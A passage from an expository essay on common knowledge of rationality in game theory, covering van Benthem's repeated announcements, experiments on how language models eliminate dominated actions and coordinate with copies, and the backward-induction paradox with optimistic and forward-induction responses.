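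| **Ann plays B** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Bob plays L with probability 2/3 and Ann chooses T or B with equal probability. If Ann observes Bob, he has to keep playing L with probability 2/3. This makes T and B equally good for her, so she can play either. Bob's expected payoff is 7/3 if she always plays T and 2/3 if she always plays B.

Observing another player in this model is weaker than reading their code in Tennenholtz's model. Bob treats Ann's strategy as fixed when he considers changing his own, even though she can see what he does, so no network of links can produce cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is strictly dominant. The copy-matcher can produce cooperation because a player who switches programs knows that the other program will respond to the switch.

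It also matters whether agents observe strategies or only the actions that result from them. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Ann sees which side Bob actually shows. She will match it, and Bob, knowing this, would rather have shown the other side. No pair of actions is consistent with these assumptions. FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that whenever a network has at least one link through which an agent observes another's actual action, some game has no possible outcome.

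More links can also make the players' reasoning harder. A computer can find a possible outcome quickly when there are no links, but FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that even one link between players who observe strategies makes the task as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. No known algorithm always finds such an equilibrium quickly.

If the links form a loop, elimination may never finish. Suppose Ann observes Bob, Bob observes Carol, and Carol observes Ann. Each can act or stay out, and staying out earns nothing. Ann's expected payoff from acting is the probability that Carol acts minus twice the probability that Bob does. The same rule applies around the loop, so Bob's is the probability that Ann acts minus twice the probability that Carol does, and Carol's is the probability that Bob acts minus twice the probability that Ann does.

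Ann is willing to act only if she thinks Carol is at least twice as likely to act as Bob. So if all three act with some positive probability, Bob's probability can't exceed 1/2, because Carol's can't exceed 1. The same argument limits Ann and Carol to 1/2. But if Carol's probability is at most 1/2, Bob's is at most 1/4, and so on. Each round halves the limit without bringing it to zero. Van Benthem's announcements always stop in a finite matrix, but here every combination of probabilities is a separate world, so there are infinitely many. The players can still notice the pattern, without working through the rounds, and conclude that they won't all act with positive probability.

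## Whether today's language models reason as the elimination requires

Language-model agents can use announcements of rationality only if they reason roughly as the elimination requires. They have to avoid dominated actions and expect others to avoid them too. For announcements to matter, hearing one must also change what an agent does or expects. Recent experiments provide considerable evidence on whether models avoid dominated actions, less on whether they expect others to, and almost none on whether announcements change their actions or expectations.

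### Avoiding dominated actions

In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open-weight models play all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. In a quarter of these games both players have a dominant action, in a quarter only the model does, and in a quarter only its opponent does. When only the opponent has a dominant action, the model has to work out which action its opponent will eliminate before choosing its own.

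The models were Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose the action that theory prescribes in 71% to 89% of cases. Like people who played the same games, they did best when both players had a dominant action and worse as the games required more reasoning. GPT-OSS made few mistakes even in the harder games.

The other three models behaved as if they were using a shortcut. They tended to pick whichever action earned more on average against an opponent who chooses at random, and they chose at chance level when that average favoured neither action. This shortcut always avoids strictly dominated actions, because the action that dominates them earns more against any opponent. In van Benthem's three-by-three game, it would keep Bob away from c but leave Ann undecided between d and e, which both earn her 1.67 on average.

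Models are less reliable when a dominated action benefits the group. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round game for four players. In each round, a player divides 20 tokens between a private account and a shared pot, and each player receives 0.4 for every token in the pot. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 whatever the others do, and in the last round no later reward can make up for it. The instruction-tuned models still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens on average in the last round, depending on their size. The largest model usually kept contributing even when told in the prompt that this was the final round.

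Teo's neutral prompt didn't ask the models to maximise their own tokens, so this apparent failure to avoid dominated actions may not be one. A model maximising the group's total would contribute everything, since each token in the pot pays out 1.6 altogether.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did tell models to maximise their own reward, and told each one that its partner was a copy. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in games played once. They scored each game so that 0 is the equilibrium payoff and 1 is the best joint payoff. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, this score would equal the average rate of cooperation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games, and most of the open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's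 Dilemma. These models therefore often chose the strictly dominated action.

Researchers disagree about how to score cooperation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, rate a model as more rational the more often it defects, whereas Sinishaw and colleagues count cooperation as a success. Cooperating makes sense for a model that expects its copy to match whatever it does, but eliminating dominated actions will then give the wrong prediction of the model's behaviour.

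### Expecting others to avoid them

The second round of elimination requires an agent to consider its opponent's payoffs. Ferraz and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four models to look for this information. The classifiers could usually identify which action the model's own payoffs favoured against a random opponent, but did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured.

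This doesn't prove that the models ignore the opponent's payoffs, because a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The models' choices suggest that they differ in how many steps ahead they think, which economists often describe in levels. A level-0 player chooses without considering the others, a level-1 player picks the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. The choices of people and of the three models without written reasoning fitted a level close to 1, while those of GPT-OSS fitted a level of about 2, as though it took the opponent's incentives into account.

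Newer models can follow such a chain much further when the prompt states its length. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used modified versions of three well-known games and one new game so that the models couldn't just repeat a published answer.

In the invented game, five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus a bonus of 10 for picking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If both neighbours pick 20, the best reply is 17, which earns 27. The best reply to 17 is 14, and the best reply to 14 is 11, but the best reply to 11 is 18. A model that keeps subtracting 3 will go wrong at the fourth step.

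When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models remained accurate up to ten steps. They erred by taking the wrong number of steps, not by miscalculating a best reply. But their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponents' depth from 30 past choices.

Van Benthem's game needs only four steps, so these models can probably do the reasoning it requires. They have difficulty deciding how much reasoning to expect from an opponent, and common knowledge of rationality would settle that. The ring game shows only part of what elimination needs, though, because its best replies run in a cycle and elimination would never lead the players to a single number.

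### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The best-known test of what players expect from one another is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and there is no point in guessing higher. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on. After k rounds, the remaining guesses go up to

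100 × (2/3)ᵏ

Twelve rounds bring this limit below 1, and only a guess of 0 survives every round.

Because only the closest guess earns anything, the deleted guesses are only weakly dominated. For example, if everyone else guesses 0, a player loses whether they guess 80 or 60. With three or more players, every guess is weakly rational in van Benthem's sense, because any alternative to it also loses against some combination of the others' guesses. Announcing weak rationality would therefore remove nothing. One could make his theorem apply by penalizing each player for the distance between their guess and the target. A guess of 66.7 would then be strictly better than any higher one.

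A player can also reach a low guess without eliminating anything. When Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) classify players' explanations in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, they count "playing above 66 makes no sense" as reasoning by dominance, but not the argument that one should not guess above 34 because others will guess 50 on average. They exclude the second argument because it starts from an assumption about how people behave.

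| Steps | Highest guess left by elimination | Best guess, starting from an average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description, for 4,200 trials in total. Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower when told their opponents were AI models than when told they were humans.

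| Description of the opponents | Median guess of the 21 models | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models like you | 0 | 3.7 |

Twelve of the 21 models had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that advanced models are self-aware in the limited sense that they adjust their strategy to the type of opponent. Kim also concludes that they consider themselves more rational than other AI models and much more rational than humans.

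The results show that many models expect more steps of reasoning from an AI than from a person. The claim about self-awareness is much weaker, because a model could produce the same guesses by recalling what people have written about a famous game. Textbooks give 0 as the answer for perfectly rational players. In the original experiment, as Teo reports, people guessed 36.7 on average, and two-thirds of that is about 24. Against humans, six of the 21 models had a median guess of exactly 22, the standard answer for a player who thinks two steps ahead. A model could switch from 22 to 0 because it associates "AI" with "rational", without having any view of itself.

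Other experiments suggest that recall matters in games like this. According to Zhang and Sarkar, Nie and colleagues (2026) found that models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on well-known games. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after changed payoffs made it wrong.

The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is a more direct test of self-awareness, but the difference is small, averaging 1.15 points across the models' medians, and 13 of the 21 models had the same median under both descriptions. Kim notes that the game can't show a difference in models that already guess 0, and that the wording of the prompt may affect the results. "Like you" might simply suggest a capable opponent.

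A model that expected its copies to guess exactly as it does should also guess 0, since no other number equals two-thirds of itself. Claude Opus 4.1's guesses against models "like you" had a median of 7.75 and a mean of 7.17. Among its own copies, the target would have been two-thirds of that mean, or about 4.8, so it didn't predict them very well.

Kim's classification also, oddly, counts GPT-4.1 nano as lacking self-awareness because it didn't treat humans differently. The model had a median of 0 against everyone, which is where unlimited elimination leads.

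The largest model in Teo's experiment guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. This is the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination, and it wins only if the others guess very high. A player who starts from 50 and multiplies by two-thirds once or twice would guess 33.3 or 22.2. The model may have multiplied 100 by two-thirds twice and stopped, without working out which of the remaining guesses was most likely to win.

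Each of Kim's models read a private description of imaginary opponents, which didn't say whether those opponents had received a similar description. No model played against another or received a message from one. The guesses therefore measure what models expect of one another before any announcement. These expectations could help agents that already think alike, but they provide no evidence that announcements produce common knowledge.

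### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested the effect of shared identity more directly. They asked 301 people and 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini to open-weight models with 8 billion parameters. In one version, any valid answer was accepted. In the others, the rules rewarded either matching a partner's answer or differing from it. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

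| Goal | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| The same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| A different answer | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Elimination can't help in these games or in Battle of the Sexes. Copies agreed 58% of the time even with no reward for matching, so they agree mostly because they are alike. Rewards still changed their behaviour in the right direction, so the models took the partner into account.

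These prompts had described the partner only as another language model. Ballestero and colleagues then repeated the experiment with prompts that described it as an identical copy. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the goal was to match and fell by 2.0 points when it was to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. The models' written reasoning mentioned copies more often, but on average the new description had little effect on their answers. Models that don't reason before answering, however, became significantly better at giving different answers.

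This makes it harder to accept Sinishaw and colleagues' suggestion that the models in their study coordinated well partly because they knew their partner was a copy. The researchers gave every model this information, so they couldn't measure its effect. Ballestero and colleagues did vary it, and their results suggest that similar habits explain most of the coordination. Two copies that both tend to pick the first sensible option will match whether or not they know they are copies.

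The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on whether copies can avoid making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in a game that rewarded different actions, while Ballestero and colleagues found that copies were much worse than people at choosing differently. The difference is probably partly because they tested older models. The design may also matter. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which could help them take different roles, whereas Ballestero and colleagues gave both copies the same prompt.

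The experiments had consistent results where they tested related models. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when it was supposed to give a different one. The smaller Gemma 3 12B scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible score, in the game that rewarded different actions.

Kim found a large difference between human and AI opponents, but Ballestero and colleagues found no significant effect from describing the partner as a person instead of a language model. The tasks can explain this, because the best answer in the guessing game depends on how many steps the opponents take, while a well-known city is a sensible choice for two players trying to name the same city, whether the partner is a person or a program. In both experiments, describing an AI partner as a copy, or as "like you", made little difference on average.

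### Learning from public information

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5 or Qwen3-Plus. Each agent had a private value between 0 and 49 and decided whether to join a project. In every round, all the agents received a public announcement about the cost of joining, not about anyone's rationality. Agents who joined earned their value plus an amount β for every participant, minus the announced cost, and those who stayed out earned nothing.

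An agent should join if its value is above some cutoff, which depends on how many others it expects to join. Elimination solves this game by shrinking the range of reasonable cutoffs in each round to at most β times its previous width. Narrowing the range from 49 to less than 1 takes three rounds if β is 0.25 and 14 rounds if β is 0.75.

GPT-5 did worse in the game that needs more rounds of elimination. When the agents had no history, the number of participants typically differed from the equilibrium by about 7 when β was 0.25 and by about 14 when it was 0.75. This is consistent with the agents stopping their reasoning after a few steps, but a stronger dependence on the other agents also magnifies any mistake.

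Liu and colleagues then let the agents see the costs and the number of participants in earlier rounds. In theory this should make no difference, because the equilibrium cutoff depends only on the current cost. When the cost rose steadily and β was 0.75, three rounds of history cut the typical error from 11.1 to 5.6. When the cost moved up and down by shrinking amounts, the error fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extend trends instead of reasoning about one another.

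Their own figures make this less clear. In another sequence, where the cost swings grew larger, three rounds of history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3 when β was 0.25. An agent that reasons well also has cause to look at the history if it doubts that the others play the equilibrium.

Teo argues that language models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning that suits the type of game and keep to it, without learning as they play. His main evidence is that the models' contributions to the shared pot stayed level or rose slightly, while people's fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. But the members of each group ran on the same model, and an agent that adjusts to its partners has no reason to contribute less if they keep contributing. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would give, it gave about half a token more for each extra token they gave.

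His conclusion is also limited to Qwen2.5, a model family that was old by 2026. Teo cites a study of 25 models by Affonso (2026), in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect learning. It shows that agents will eventually play a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game if they form accurate beliefs from past play and learn to respond well to them, and it argues that language models can do both. This does not settle whether models would do so within the few rounds that agents usually have, and the trouble that Zhang and Sarkar's models had with 30 past choices suggests they might not.

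### A test with repeated announcements

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment in which AI agents repeatedly announce their rationality to one another, although one may exist. Such an experiment would need unfamiliar games that take several rounds to solve and can't be solved with the usual shortcuts. Raising both 4s in van Benthem's game to 5 makes it suitable.

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c |
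|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays d** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann plays e** | 0, 2 | 5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays f** | 0, 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 0 |

Elimination still removes c, f, b and e in turn. But an agent that assumes its opponent chooses at random will now pick e or b instead of d or a. Experimenters could generate many such games by computer, with new payoffs and meaningless names for the actions.

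To give every agent some initial doubt about its opponents, suppose that half the agents in the group are language models that reason correctly and half are programs that choose at random, and that every agent knows this. Each agent commits to an action, and then both players post "yes" or "no" in every round, as on the marketplace log. The experimenters would compare three conditions:

- **No announcements:** The agents post nothing.
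- **True announcements:** A checking program posts "yes" only if the agent's action is weakly rational given the log so far, and all the agents know this.
- **False announcements:** The random choosers post "yes" whatever they have picked, and all the agents know this too.

After each post, the experimenters would privately ask Ann how likely Bob is to have picked each action. If she has picked d, every post so far is "yes", and the announcements are true, her answers should be as follows.

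| Bob's posts so far | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One or two | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Three or four | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bob's first "yes" rules out c, but it doesn't prove that he reasons correctly, because a random chooser that picked b would also have posted "yes". Only his third "yes" rules out b. If the announcements are absent or false, Ann's answers should stay as they are in the first row.

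The answers would show how a model uses the announcements. A model that treats "yes" as a cue for the equilibrium would become certain of a after the first post. A model that accepts unverified claims would give the same answers whether the announcements were true or false. The experimenters would have to ask for these probabilities, not just record actions, because d is Ann's best choice in every row of the table.

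They should also ask Ann what she thinks Bob expects of her, since common knowledge requires the higher levels too. Another condition with equally frequent but irrelevant posts would show whether repetition alone changes the answers. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 60% one by the usual statistical standards would require about 150 different games per model in each condition.

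## Whether belief in rationality survives an unexpected move

In the games so far, Ann and Bob each choose without seeing the other's move. But agents often take turns, as when one makes an offer and the other replies. An agent may then see its partner make a move that a rational partner would never make, given everything announced before play. Game theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about what the agent should believe next.

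### Backward induction

Pacuit gives an example with up to three moves. Ann can stop or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop or continue. If he continues too, Ann makes a final choice between taking more for herself and sharing.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1 | 1 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 0 | 3 |
| Both continue, Ann takes | 5 | 2 |
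| Both continue, Ann shares | 4 | 4 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the end. At the final choice, Ann would stop because she prefers 5 to 4. Bob expects this, so he would stop before then and get 3 rather than continue and get 2. Ann expects him to stop, which would leave her with 0, so she stops at once. Each earns 1, although they could have earned 4 each.

Van Benthem gets the same result from repeated announcements. The worlds are now the four ways the game can end, and the players announce that nobody makes a dominated move. A move is dominated if every remaining ending after it is worse for the mover than every remaining ending after some alternative. The first announcement removes the ending in which Ann shares. Bob can now earn only 2 by continuing, so the second announcement removes the ending in which Ann takes. Ann can now earn only 0 by continuing, so the third removes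 the ending in which Bob stops. Van Benthem states that this process reaches the backward-induction solution on every finite game tree.

Van Benthem also considers a more cooperative announcement, that no player makes a move if another move could lead to an outcome better for both players than any the first move allows. In this game, one such announcement removes both endings in which somebody stops, because sharing would give both players more. Ann could still either take or share, so he suggests a further announcement such as "I will repay favours". If the players instead went back to announcing ordinary rationality, only the ending in which Ann takes would remain, and Bob would get 2 when he could have had 3. Bob therefore needs some reason to expect Ann to repay the favour before he accepts the cooperative announcement.

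### The paradox

Suppose Ann continues after three announcements of ordinary rationality. The model has no remaining world in which she does this, so it doesn't specify what Bob would believe. But Ann's reason to stop was what Bob would do if she continued. Backward induction assumes that he would still expect her to choose 5 over 4, even though he has just seen her do something that common knowledge of rationality rules out.

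If Bob reacts differently, Ann's best choice may change. He does better by continuing if he thinks the chance that she will share is above 1/2. Ann does better by continuing if she thinks the chance that Bob will continue is above 1/5, since she can then take 5. The move that seems to show Ann is irrational can therefore be rational, provided it makes Bob doubt her rationality.

In lecture slides on a similar game, Pacuit and Roy give two kinds of explanation Bob could have for Ann's unexpected move. Either she made a mistake, or she wasn't convinced that he was rational and had the right beliefs about her. Both imply that rationality was not common knowledge.

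### Aumann's defence

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players see all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states the theorem for finite games without relevant ties, meaning roughly that a player about to move never earns the same from two endings that are still possible.

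The theorem assumes what Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every one of their turns, including turns they know will never come. This rationality is common knowledge at the start of play. Before Ann moves, both players know that she would take at the end and that Bob would therefore stop. So she stops, and nothing contradicts what they knew. Aumann considers the argument behind the paradox "unsound".

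He also gives a proof that avoids the dispute about turns that are never reached, by assuming only common knowledge that players choose rationally at the turns they do reach. The proof covers centipede games, and it applies to Pacuit's example because both players rank the endings as they would in the three-move centipede game. If the last turn that play could reach under this assumption were Ann's final choice, she would take, and Bob would have done better to stop just before. If it were Bob's turn, he would stop, and Ann would have done better to stop before him. Play therefore cannot go past the first turn.

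This proof works only if we judge players by what they know when they move. In one of Aumann's examples, Bob doesn't know at the start whether Ann will continue. If we judge him by what he knew at the start, he counts as rational even if he continues knowing that she will stop at her next turn. The weaker assumption also fails to produce backward induction in some games outside the centipede family.

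Both proofs show that Ann will stop if the assumptions hold, but neither establishes what Bob should believe if she continues. He needs to know this if his partner might malfunction.

### Three objections

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone departs from the expected path. In the three-move game, Bob might continue after seeing Ann continue. Binmore later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified only by reinterpreting what "knowledge" means.

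Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, objects that players may start with a common belief in rationality and lose it during play. He shows that in a particular game, rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every play. The three-move game has the same problem. Suppose Ann has continued and both players share a common belief that everyone has been and will be rational. Bob then believes that she would take if he continued, so he stops. But Ann would have foreseen this, and by continuing she gave up 1 for 0, so she wasn't rational. Reny concludes that when the common belief can break down, departing from backward induction can be perfectly rational.

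Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's theorem. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that both results are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this turn" differently. Roughly, Aumann assumes the player would still have the same beliefs about the others' strategies on reaching that turn, while Stalnaker allows the player to revise them.

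The difference can matter even when the players want the same thing. Suppose Ann and Bob always earn equal amounts. Each gets 2 if Ann stops at once, or 1 if she continues and Bob stops. If both continue, Ann chooses whether each gets 0 or 3. Under backward induction, both continue and each earns 3. But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at once and would take her continuing as a sign that she is faulty. If he then thought she had less than a 1/3 chance of choosing 3, he would stop. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and each earns 2.

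Both players are rational at every turn under Stalnaker's interpretation, and this is common knowledge at the start. But Bob's plan is irrational under Aumann's interpretation, because Bob knows at the start that Ann would choose 3. Two agents that work properly can therefore keep each other from a better result if they treat every unexpected move as a malfunction.

### Optimism about future choices

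Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper avoid Reny's contradiction by separating what players believe about future choices from what they believe about past ones. As Pacuit explains, they assume that players are "unwaveringly optimistic": whatever players observe, they still believe that everyone will choose rationally from then on.

In their model, nobody rules out any ending before play begins, a condition they call an open future. Each player ranks the endings by plausibility. In the three-move game, the ranking from most to least plausible could be Ann stops, Bob stops, Ann takes, and Ann shares. In a 2010 lecture, van Benthem shows that players can reach such a ranking through soft updates, which demote endings with dominated moves instead of discarding them. Three radical upgrades, a type of soft update, are enough in this game.

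Each move then works as a public announcement that eliminates the endings it makes impossible. If Ann continues, her move eliminates the ending in which she stops immediately. Of the remaining endings, Bob still finds the one in which she takes more plausible than the one in which she shares, so he stops. He can conclude that her first move was a mistake without expecting her to make another.

A common belief is stable if it would survive the public announcement of any true statement. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper prove that players commonly believe in the backward-induction outcome if they have two things:

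- common knowledge of the game's structure and of the open future
- a common stable belief that everyone will choose rationally whenever it is their turn

Agents that share a log can verify one another's moves, so it makes sense to treat those moves as hard information and rationality as a belief the agents can hold without proof.

Optimism is reasonable when one error is weak evidence about the next choice, as with an agent that chooses partly at random. It is riskier when faults persist. Suppose 5% of agents have a fault that makes them always continue and then share, while the others follow backward induction but choose the wrong move 2% of the time. When Bob sees Ann continue, he should think it 72% likely that she has the fault and 73% likely that she will share. He should therefore continue, though an optimist would not. The optimist's choice is correct only if fewer than about 1.9%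 of agents have the fault.

A sound agent could exploit this by continuing on purpose, so that Bob mistakes it for a faulty one, and then taking 5. If all sound agents did this, Bob would learn nothing from Ann's first move. He would think she was only about 7% likely to share, so he should stop.

### Forward induction

An optimist can dismiss a surprising move as a slip, but a player who uses forward induction treats it as evidence of what the other player is trying to achieve. In Battle of the Sexes, Ann earns 2 if she meets Bob at the first place and 1 if they meet at the second. If she could have 1.5 for certain by declining to play, and Bob sees her decide to play, she can't be planning to go to the second place, where she would earn at most 1. He should therefore go to the first. He couldn't infer this from optimism about her future choices, because either place is a rational choice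 if she expects to meet him there.

De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, states a general rule that he credits to Pierpaolo Battigalli: players always attribute to one another the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits the moves they have seen, even surprising ones. At the first degree, a player chooses optimally given some beliefs. At each higher degree, the player also believes that the others have reached the degree below. In the three-move game, the following plans fit each degree.

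| Degree | Ann's possible plans | Bob's possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop, or continue and take | Stop or continue |
| 2 | Stop, or continue and take | Stop |
| 3 | Stop | Stop |

If Ann continues, she can't have reached the third degree, but she may have reached the second. Bob therefore concludes that she is rational and believes that he is too, but that she hopes he will wrongly expect her to share. He expects her to take, so he stops. An optimist, who might have regarded her move as a slip, would also stop.

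To apply the principle, Bob must keep a separate belief about each degree until a move refutes it. If he held only the belief about the highest degree, a surprise would leave him free to think anything about Ann, including that she was irrational. De Vito's players are also cautious, like those of Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler. They consider less sophisticated strategies infinitely less likely but not impossible. De Vito proves that the surviving strategies are those left after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated ones.

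A surprising move may also reveal a player's goals. According to *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), if an opponent's choice would be irrational under the payoffs a player had attributed to them, the player should, if possible, attribute payoffs that make it rational. For instance, Ann's owner may have told her to prefer equal shares. If Bob had considered this possible from the start, he would have two rational explanations for her continuing. She may want to share, or she may be selfish and hope that he thinks she wants to share. Both fit the principle, so he would need other evidence about her instructions to choose between them.

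### When the two rules disagree

Optimism and forward induction can also lead to different actions. Suppose Ann and Bob now alternate for up to four turns, with Ann moving first.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at his first turn | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at the end | 0 | 4 |
| Bob shares at the end | 4 | 3 |

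By backward induction, Bob would stop at his last turn, so Ann would stop at her second turn, Bob would stop at his first, and Ann therefore stops at once. If she continues instead, an optimistic Bob still expects her to stop at her next turn. Continuing would then earn him 1, so he stops and gets 2.

If Bob reasons by forward induction, he continues. Ann gave up a certain 3, and she can earn more only if Bob shares. If she chose rationally, she will continue again in the hope that he will share, and he can then take 4 instead. Continuing is better for him than stopping if he thinks the probability that she will continue again is above 1/3.

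In his 2010 lecture, van Benthem lists three other ways to interpret an unexpected move: an error, an offer to cooperate, or the behaviour of an automaton that tends to continue. The table shows what Bob should do after Ann's first move if he is sure of his explanation for it.

| Bob's explanation | Three-move game | Four-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Ann slipped and will now choose rationally | Stop, because she will take | Stop, because she will stop next |
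| Ann is making a rational gamble | Stop, because she will take | Continue, because she will too |
| Ann is offering to cooperate | Continue, because she will share | Continue, because she will too |
| Ann always continues | Continue, because she will share | Continue, because she will too |

Ann's first move depends on which explanation she thinks Bob would adopt. In the three-move game, she should stop if she is sure he would see a slip or a gamble, but continue if she thinks there is more than a 1/5 chance that he would see an offer or an automaton. Agents that move in turn therefore need to know how their partners respond to surprises, and they don't learn this from an announcement of rationality before play. Van Benthem leaves open how to add such responses to his analysis of repeated announcements.
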